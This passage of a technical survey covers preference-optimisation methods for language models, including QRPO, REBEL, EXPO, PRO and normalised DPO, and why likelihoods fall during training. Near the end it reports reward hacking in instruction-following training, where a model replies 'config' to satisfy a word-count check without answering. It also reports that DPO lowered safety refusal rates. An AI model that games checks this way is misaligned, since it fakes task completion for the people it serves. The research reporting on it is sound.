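This value is exact and the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77, so the target log-ratio is (q − 0.77) / 0.1.

| Quantile | Target log-ratio | Likelihood compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.3 | 10 times as high |
| 0.90 | 1.3 | 3.7 times as high |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | −2.7 | 15 times lower |
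| 0.10 | −6.7 | 810 times lower |

With β = 0.1, a top-quantile response should become about ten times more likely than under the reference model, and a median one about fifteen times less likely. Only the best 23% of the reference model's responses should gain probability, and that share falls to 5% when β = 0.01. The largest possible increase is a factor of about 1/β, and the optimal policy behaves roughly as if it sampled 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and kept the best.

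The quantile is closely related to IPO's reward, which is a response's chance of beating a random one from the reference model. The two would be equal if people always chose the response with the higher score.

The reward can also be another function f of the quantile. Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, which can be computed numerically once before training. In preliminary tests, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm of the quantile worked slightly worse than the quantile itself.

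### How accurate the quantiles are

The exact formula for Z moves the estimation problem to the quantiles. Before training, Matrenok and colleagues sample between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model and score them. A training response's estimated quantile is the share of these n responses that score no higher than it does, with a standard error of

√(q(1 − q) / n)

For a median response and n = 10, the standard error is 0.16. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 gives an error of 1.6 nats in the target log-ratio, or a factor of about 5 in likelihood. The estimates are right on average, so errors can partly cancel over a large dataset, but many individual targets are far off.

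Drawing more samples from the reference model helped when that model had also written the training responses. It made little difference when a stronger model had written them, because most of those responses scored higher than nearly all of the reference model's, and one to three samples were enough to show that.

Tied rewards are another source of error. In programming tasks, where the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes, many of the reference model's solutions may pass none. These solutions then all have the same quantile, so the formula for Z is no longer exact. Matrenok and colleagues treat these pass rates as continuous, and provide a separate calculation for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values.

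### Results for QRPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. They started from Mistral 7B Instruct and a Llama 8B model that had already undergone supervised training, and used two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM provided both the preference labels for DPO and SimPO and the scores for REBEL and QRPO. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Its last column shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

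| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

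QRPO had the best or joint-best score in every column, but it never led the next method by more than 3 points. REBEL also used the reward values, yet it did no better than DPO in chat and did worse in programming, so access to those values can't fully explain QRPO's results. REBEL may have been at a disadvantage because Matrenok and colleagues ran it with a fixed reference model instead of in repeated rounds.

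The settings used in the chat experiments also make their results weak evidence for fitting reward values. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference model response, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. It indicated only whether the training response scored at least as well as that one response, which is close to an ordinary preference label.

The best chat results came from a beta of 0.0003. At that value, the target log-ratio is +8 for a quantile of 1 and about −3,300 for a quantile of 0. For a 300-token response, reaching the second target would make the average token about 60,000 (e¹¹) times less likely. Training almost certainly stopped long before that, so the loss must have mainly set the direction in which likelihoods changed. Matrenok and colleagues report that models trained with a small beta improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. They consider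 such settings unsuitable for training a model on many tasks at once.

At a beta of 0.1, the targets are reachable, and the average fitted log-ratios at least had the correct signs by the end of training. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, which correspond to average targets of +1.4 and −3.2 nats. On held-out prompts, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses fell at first but ended above zero, while that of the rejected responses ended below zero. With betas of 0.01 or less, both averages fell, as expected from the higher thresholds. These checks cover only the sign of the log-ratios, and a stricter test would compare each response's fitted log-ratio with its target.

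### Errors in the reward model

A policy trained to reproduce reward values also reproduces the reward model's mistakes, including errors in magnitude that would not show up in a pairwise label. Sun and colleagues measured how much such mistakes can hurt performance by training a reward model on the judge's preference pairs and using it in place of the judge. The 70-billion-parameter policy then barely improved on its starting point (last two rows of their results). During training, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell. DPO reached 82.2% from preference pairs alone, so replacing labels with estimated rewards can give worse results.

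Copying a reward model's scores can also preserve its strengths. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract the usual bias towards long responses. Matrenok and colleagues found that, among Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher log-ratios under the DPO and SimPO policies, but this trend was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL. They suggest that converting ArmoRM's scores into preference labels brought the length bias back. However, the QRPO Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before adjusting for length and 49.8% after, so it probably wrote much longer answers.

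Quantiles limit the effect of extreme scoring errors. If a reward model gives a nonsensical response a score of 1,000, REBEL's target gap becomes very large, while the quantile QRPO uses can't exceed 1. However, a wrong score that moves a response from the bottom of the ranking to the top harms QRPO as much as REBEL.

Robust regression addresses a different problem, which is that users' preferences may differ from those in the training data. Sahu and Wells modify REBEL to minimise the worst average loss over all datasets within a set distance of the training data. They measure distance in three ways, each with its own algorithm:

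- With the KL divergence, each pair gets a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). If τ is 2, a pair with a loss of 3 counts 2.7 times as much as a pair with a loss of 1.
- With the chi-squared divergence, only pairs whose loss is above a threshold count, and the algorithm recalculates the threshold at each step.
- With the Wasserstein distance, a penalty discourages solutions whose loss changes sharply when the data change slightly.

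In a controlled test with GPT-2, Sahu and Wells trained on a reward that was 10% "anger" and 90% "fear", then changed the mixture. The average rewards of DPO and ordinary REBEL fell steadily as the mixture moved further from the one used in training, while the chi-squared version's stayed high. They also trained Llama models on response pairs scored by ArmoRM and tested them on human preference pairs from HH-RLHF, which they had not used in training.

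| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO, KL weights | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, KL weights | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Sahu and Wells call these figures win rates, but they measure reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response had the higher log-ratio. This does not involve judging generated text. The results suggest that regression on reward values makes the log-ratio a slightly better reward model on unfamiliar data than DPO does. REBEL's lead over DPO was about 2 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each figure. Robust weighting helped both methods by a similar or larger amount.

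None of this protects against a reward model that is wrong in a consistent direction. The theory behind robust REBEL assumes that errors in the reward differences average out to zero. That assumption would fail if, for example, the reward model always overrated long answers. Giving more weight to pairs with a high loss could make the problem worse, because wrongly scored pairs are often the hardest to fit.

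### Limited coverage and arbitrary scales

Regression sets targets only for the responses in the data, so probability can still drift to text that nobody has scored. Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets for single responses limit this drift, because each target specifies how far a likelihood should move. Their results support the argument only for large betas. With small betas, QRPO lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses and depended on the policy moving the lost probability to better responses.

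Sampling from the current policy is a more direct remedy, because it provides scores for text that the policy has started to favour. REBEL does this in every round. Even then, Sahu and Wells's guarantees assume that the sampled pairs in each round differ in every feature that matters to the policy. If the policy never produces two responses that differ in politeness, for example, the data cannot determine how much politeness should change a response's likelihood.

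The scale of the rewards is another difficulty. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the preference labels unchanged but makes REBEL's target gaps ten times as large. DPO training on Magpie-Air raised the Llama model's average ArmoRM score by 0.038, from 0.152 to 0.190. At a beta of 0.1, two responses whose scores differed by that much would have a target gap of only 0.4 nats. Developers can compensate by tuning beta or the step size, but a setting that works for one reward model may fail for another.

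Quantiles remove this problem because any transformation that keeps the order of the rewards leaves them unchanged. They also remove the arbitrary offset between prompts, but they discard the original spacing between rewards. If the reference model's best two responses out of 100 have rewards of 3 and 30, their quantiles are 0.99 and 1.00. QRPO fits the policy to a response's rank among the reference model's responses, which provides more information than a pairwise label but less than the full reward.

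Quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves. Once nearly all of the policy's responses outscore the reference model's, their quantiles are all close to 1. Developers can then make the current policy the new reference model and train again. If the reward stays fixed, N rounds at a given beta lead to the same optimal policy as one round with beta divided by N, but each round requires a smaller change to the policy.

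### Training without an implicit reward

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (EXPO) questions the whole approach of treating a log-ratio as a reward. It argues that the ideal policy should produce responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them:

chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = π\*(y₁ | x) / (π\*(y₁ | x) + π\*(y₂ | x))

Suppose a reference model's probabilities for three responses to a prompt are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these already match people's preferences, so people prefer the first response to the second by two to one. DPO would still change the probabilities. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio between the first two by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the first response ends up with 99.95% of the probability. The paper proves that for every loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO, if training improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is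 poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal. REBEL would also move the policy away from such a reference model, because its target gap is zero only if the rewards are equal.

The paper's simulations support this. The ideal probabilities for the three responses were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With almost no weight on the reference model, DPO and IPO put all the probability on the most popular response, while EXPO converged to the ideal probabilities.

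The seriousness of this objection depends on what the policy is for. Matching the spread of people's preferences makes sense for requests such as story ideas, where variety has value. It makes less sense when only one answer is correct. If 30% of people prefer an answer that contains a common misconception, a policy that matched preferences perfectly would regularly repeat the misconception, the outcome Rafailov and colleagues warned about.

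EXPO has two versions. One adds two terms:

log(1 + π(y_w | x) ⁻¹ π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y | x), where y is a sample from the reference model

The first term fits the preferences, and the second trains the policy to keep producing the reference model's typical responses. The other version is a regression. It converts the policy's and the reference model's likelihoods for a pair into preference probabilities, p and p_ref, and minimises

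(p − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ)])²

Neither version of EXPO derives a reward from the usual KL-penalised objective, but the first version still links likelihood to reward. Its first term equals −log σ(S_w − S_l), where S_w and S_l are the summed log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses. This is CPO's comparison term with a beta of 1. If a policy fitted the preferences perfectly, a response's summed log-likelihood would equal its Bradley-Terry reward plus a constant for the prompt, as in the special case of a uniform reference model.

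On real data, the paper reports that both versions had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4, when used to train Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on film reviews. However, both versions use summed log-likelihoods, so the length problem returns. For the earlier pair, with a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one, the first version's comparison term is 80. In the regression version, p is about 10⁻³⁵ and the gradient almost vanishes, so the policy would learn practically nothing from the pair.

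## How likelihood and quality move during preference training

During preference training, the likelihood of the preferred responses often falls while the loss improves. The policy's writing can still get better for a while. Researchers disagree about whether the fall in likelihood is harmless, necessary, or a fault that a better loss would remove.

### Why both likelihoods can fall

A pairwise loss fixes only the difference between two scores, not their level. In the earlier example, where the reference model's summed log-likelihoods were −205 and −118, DPO with a beta of 0.1 gives these two policies the same loss:

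| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Log-ratios | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −200 | −120 | +5 and −2 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | −250 | −170 | −45 and −52 | 7 | 0.40 |

The preferred response is about 10¹⁹ times less likely under policy B than under the reference model. The lost probability has moved to text outside the preference comparisons.

Adding the same constant to both log-likelihoods in a pair doesn't change the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. The gradient doesn't correct this later, because the pair's weight also depends only on the gap between them.

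This property allows likelihood displacement, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define in *Unintentional Unalignment* as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can make preferred responses much less likely even as it widens the gap between them and the rejected ones. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −437, so the gap grew from 12 to 129 nats. *ACPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where the preferred response's implicit reward rises briefly under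 DPO and then declines.

Conflicting labels illustrate the problem. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that any policy that treats the first two equally then minimizes DPO's loss, whether it splits its probability between them or puts it all on the third.

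### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They trained three models to give one-token answers to questions about whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
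|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Displacement was mostly harmless when the preferred and rejected answers had opposite meanings, but when they meant nearly the same thing, training could make an answer with the opposite meaning more likely.

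The explanation is how a model computes its logits. The model stores a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A training step on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share.

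In a made-up two-dimensional example, let the vectors be (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction (−1, 1). Adding this vector to the state changes the logit of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +4. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. If "Yes" and "Never" start out equally likely, the probability of "No" falls.

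For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let h_w be the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred response, and h_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

Researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell more when the scores were higher, and rose when they were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had no such relationship with the change in log-likelihood. Length also matters, because pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response.

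The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two responses to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to favour refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

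Razin and colleagues don't conclude that displacement is always harmful. DPO has improved many general-purpose chat models, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to acceptable text.

### Likelihood and win probability

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC-HF's, each at six settings. At regular intervals during training, they measured the average log-likelihood per token of the preferred responses in a validation set. To track quality, they also had each policy answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to estimate the probability that its answers would beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

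Win probability tended to be highest at intermediate likelihoods. Past that peak, higher likelihood went with lower win probability, which Shi and colleagues call likelihood over-optimisation. For both models, a quadratic curve fit the data better than a straight line, with a typical error about 25% lower.

A wide likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses did not predict quality any better. The best policies did not combine the highest likelihood for preferred responses with the lowest for rejected ones, and DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps deteriorated after about 1,000 steps.

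These results don't show that lowering the likelihood causes the improvement. In the DPO and IPO runs, likelihood fell as training progressed, so the checkpoints with the highest likelihood were often ones that had learned little about the preferences. Points from the same run are not independent, so the curve is less certain than it would be with as many independent points. Response length is unlikely to explain the results, since its correlation with likelihood was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

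The best likelihood also depends on the task. Policies with higher likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, while those with lower likelihood produced more varied text. A developer who wants accurate recall might therefore stop training earlier than one who wants good open-ended answers.

### Two warning signs

Because likelihood alone doesn't show when to stop training, Shi and colleagues looked at how policies distribute probability over the next token and identified two warning signs.

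The first is a rise and then a fall in entropy among the ten most likely tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the one in the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.8, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. As training lowers that probability to 0.5, entropy rises to 1 bit and the policy's output becomes more varied. If the probability keeps falling to 0.2, entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the other token is now more likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as win probability.

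The hinge loss usually failed differently. Entropy among the ten most likely tokens kept rising, but their combined probability shrank. The policy then sampled unlikely tokens more often, which can cause errors such as switching language in the middle of an answer.

Developers can monitor both quantities without a judge model. Shi and colleagues suggest using them to stop training early or to adjust the strength of a supervised term. They didn't test such a rule, and the right threshold would probably vary, since some requests need a wide range of answers.

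### Quality and distance from the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues measured how quality varied with the distance between the policy and the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small beta, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model deteriorated less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

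The researchers fitted a formula that earlier work had used for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where its derivative is zero. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence therefore supports a rise and fall more strongly than this particular equation.

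Win rates followed the same pattern when the average log-ratio of held-out preferred responses replaced the KL divergence. They improved as these responses became less likely than under the reference model, then declined once the responses' likelihood had fallen too far. Because the responses and the reference model were fixed, this log-ratio changes by the same amount as the policy's average log-likelihood for those responses. The result therefore agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that quality peaks at an intermediate likelihood.

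Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy during training was clearly related to win rate.

### Restoring the missing comparisons

Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to comparisons that DPO leaves out. Let g be beta times the gap between a pair's log-ratios. The DPO loss can be split exactly:

−log σ(g) = −g/2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(g)) + log 2

The KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(g), where g is the gap. When g is 0.7, the three parts are −0.35, 0.06 and 0.69, which add up to 0.40. The first part, which the paper calls the optimizer, falls as the gap widens. The second part is the KL term, which the paper calls the regularizer, and it grows as the gap moves away from zero in either direction.

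When averaged over all possible pairs, the optimizer term depends on how often each response beats a random alternative. The regularizer doesn't depend on the labels, so it can include comparisons with text that nobody judged, but ordinary DPO calculates it only for the labelled pair.

Policies A and B had the same DPO loss. Suppose that all other text has a log-ratio of about zero. Comparing the two labelled responses with that text adds 0.04 to the regularizer for policy A and 3.5 for policy B, so the extra comparisons favour policy A, which kept both responses likely.

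Guo and colleagues prove that, with the full regularizer, any optimal policy multiplies the probability of every unjudged response by the same factor. It multiplies the probabilities of preferred responses by a larger factor and those of rejected responses by a smaller one. Calculating the full regularizer is impossible in practice, so their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), treats all unjudged responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the judged responses.

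For ordinary responses, that probability is so close to 1 under both models that its log-ratio is practically zero. Guo and colleagues simply set it to zero in their experiments. If r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + c(r_w) + c(r_l), where c(r) = −½ log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r)

In practice, PRO is DPO with an added term that pulls each log-ratio towards zero. For a single pair, DPO's loss has no minimum, but PRO's has one where the reward is about +0.76 for the preferred response and −0.76 for the other. With a beta of 0.1, these rewards correspond to log-ratios of +7.6 and −7.6, so the preferred response should become more likely than it was before training.

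### PRO's results

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and searched over beta for each method. PRO-P uses pairs of responses, while PRO-B and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) use responses individually labelled good or bad. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval |
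|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.87 | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 14.6% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.06 | 29.0% |
| PRO-B | 20.5% | 21.5% | 6.06 | 30.1% |

PRO-P scored about 2 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with length-adjusted scores, but not with raw scores. Its advantage was clearer on IFEval. On a science test and TruthfulQA, the two methods scored within about half a point of each other.

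The likelihoods matched the theory's predictions. Under DPO, the preferred responses' implicit rewards rose at first and then declined steadily, while under PRO they stayed positive. In another experiment, with Pythia 6.9B and a beta of 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped substantially. The length of PRO's answers and its win rate stayed close to their first measured values.

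KTO's loss depends on more than the gap within a pair, so it should not suffer from underdetermination. Yet in the Pythia experiment, the KTO policy's average response length rose from 114 to 236, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Determining the level of the likelihoods is evidently not enough to keep a policy from deteriorating.

PRO's performance can also depend heavily on the regularizer's weight. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses, PRO-B won 5.6% of comparisons at the default weight of 2.5 and 57.2% at a weight of 17.5, more than the 53.4% it won with all the data.

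### Normalising the implicit reward

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) explains displacement through the partition function, Z(x). If the implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio, Z(x) is the sum of the policy's probabilities over all responses, which must equal 1. DPO's loss cancels Z(x) and uses only two responses per prompt, so it does not discourage both from losing probability to other responses.

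The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain one comparison, in which B is preferred to A. Training could lower A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, which would make B twice as likely as A but raise the unseen C to 0.7. If A and B had to keep their combined probability of 0.7, the same two-to-one ratio would put A at about 0.23 and B at about 0.47, and C would stay at 0.3.

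To discourage the first outcome, Im and colleagues add a penalty. With p again as the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, the penalty is

λ × (log [(p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref)])²

where "ref" marks the values under the reference model. N-DPO adds this to the length-averaged DPO loss, and N-SimPO adds it to the SimPO loss. Unlike SimPO, N-SimPO therefore needs a reference model.

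This penalty raises or lowers the total likelihood to restore it, whereas a supervised term always raises the preferred response's likelihood. The penalty also lets the policy shift likelihood from the rejected response to the preferred one.

However, a sum of geometric means is not a probability, so keeping it constant does not keep the responses' actual combined probability constant. The penalty can also be weak. Policy B lowers the sum from 0.67 to 0.47, which adds only 0.012 to the loss at the largest λ the researchers tried, 0.1. With a beta of 3, the length-averaged DPO loss is 0.63 for policy A and 0.35 for policy B, so the combined loss would still be lower for policy B.

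### The trade-offs measured

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates and, in brackets, the average change from the original model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
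| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| SimPO | 26.3% (−3.3) | 26.7% (+1.1) | 5.2% (−0.7) |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% (−3.4) | 25.5% (+3.7) | 8.7% (−4.8) |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. N-SimPO lowered the win rate on Llama by about 1 point but improved test scores, and it did the reverse on OLMo. On Mistral, it made almost no difference.

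Only part of N-DPO's gain comes from the penalty, because N-DPO also divides by length. In a separate test, adding the penalty to length-averaged DPO raised the win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. Llama scored 28.5% in that test without the penalty, more than N-DPO's 25.0% in the main results, so the choice of settings mattered more than the penalty. The N-DPO runs in the main comparison also used about three times DPO's learning rate on every model.

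### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im and colleagues also found that most tokens in the DPO-trained Llama model had a log-ratio between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely.

The table shows the corresponding figures for the other two models. Outliers are the tokens with the lowest log-ratios. They all fall below −2 and make up at most about 5% of the total.

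| | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: N-DPO | OLMo: DPO | OLMo: N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio, all tokens | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Share of tokens that are outliers | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Average log-ratio, outliers | −4.1 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −4.5 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −40.3 | −57.4 | −27.9 |

Under DPO, outliers account for about two thirds of the net fall in log-likelihood on both models. Outliers are by definition the tokens whose log-likelihood fell most, so they must account for a disproportionate share. But if the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, that share would be only about 40%.

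Im and colleagues use this concentration to explain why text improves while likelihood falls. If a few tokens cause most of the drop, the policy's predictions for the rest of the response have barely changed, so it can keep its general writing ability. The types of token partly fit this explanation. Line breaks, full stops and common words such as "the" were frequent outliers, and a change in their likelihood may reflect a different layout or sentence structure rather than a loss of knowledge.

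The explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it directly by restoring the likelihood of only the outlier tokens and checking whether the quality of the text changed. The table also shows that N-DPO did not reduce the overall fall in likelihood, since its average log-ratio was lower than DPO's on both models. On Mistral, its outliers were also more extreme. N-DPO still had the higher win rate, so a smaller fall in likelihood can't be the general reason for its success.

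### Does the likelihood have to fall?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that likelihoods must fall for the model to improve, up to a point. Developers often first train the reference model on the preferred responses, so these responses resemble its samples. The log-ratio of the policy's likelihood to the reference model's, averaged over samples from the reference model, is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This is negative whenever the two models differ, so some fall in likelihood is unavoidable.

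QRPO's targets lead to a similar conclusion. At a beta of 0.1, a response should gain probability only if it beats 77% of the reference model's responses. If the reference model wrote both responses in each pair and the labeler always chose the one with the higher reward, the preferred response would beat 67% on average, so its average target log-ratio would be about −1. Even perfect training would therefore cause mild displacement, but the lost probability would go to better responses rather than arbitrary text.

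With PRO, the preferred responses stayed more likely than under the reference model while the win rate more than doubled, so a model can improve without their likelihood falling. The data may explain the difference, because Guo and colleagues took the highest-rated of four responses as the preferred one and did not first train the Mistral model on those responses. The more the preferred responses improve on what the reference model usually writes, the more reason there is for their likelihood to rise.

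Results also differ on whether it helps to add a supervised term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses. The term preserved refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues found that it had an effect only when it changed the likelihood, and that too high a likelihood could still reduce quality. In Im and colleagues' comparison, it produced the best test scores for Mistral but cut Llama's win rate from the original model's 18.8% to 4.1%. It also made Llama's implicit reward, measured by the length-averaged log-ratio, worse than guessing: it ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% for DPO.

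## Reinforcement learning with likelihood in the reward

Preference training uses labels to determine which of two responses should become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. If the reward includes likelihood, text that is likely but bad also earns reward, and training can amplify it once the policy happens to produce some. Reinforcement learning is therefore a stricter test than preference training of whether likelihood can stand in for quality. A correlation between likelihood and quality on ordinary samples is not enough, because the policy soon stops producing such samples.

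### What a likelihood reward does to a policy

Suppose that the reward is α times a response's summed log-likelihood under the reference model, with the usual KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is therefore a sharpened version of the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true rewards were 0, 1 and 2. If α equals β, the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.24 because the reference model's most likely response, A, has the lowest true reward.

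Other methods reward a response's likelihood under the policy itself, which changes during training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a range of rewards that a model can compute without labels, including the average log-likelihood and the probability of the whole response. The paper's theory predicts that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. In its experiments, performance rose at first and later collapsed with every such method. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

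Sharpening helps when a model's confident answers are usually right. Zenn and Geiping found within-prompt correlations centred near zero on five of six benchmarks, which suggests that this condition often fails.

### A likelihood bonus for following instructions

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested likelihood on requests with constraints that a program can check. The ordinary reward is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, regardless of how well it answers the request. In one example, a user asked a model trained on this reward to explain some code without using any word more than five times. The model replied "config", which passes the check.

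The case for adding likelihood comes from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The program's check stands in for the first term on the right. The second term, which the ordinary reward omits, is the response's log-likelihood given the request without its constraints. The third is the same for every response. Yoon and colleagues estimate the second term with the average log-likelihood per token under the frozen starting model, although the term in Bayes' rule is the sum over tokens.

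Their direct bonus is 0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood), and only responses that satisfy at least one constraint receive it. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on the benchmark IFBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10. The last three rows show CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), the researchers' own method.

| Reward in training | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
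|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
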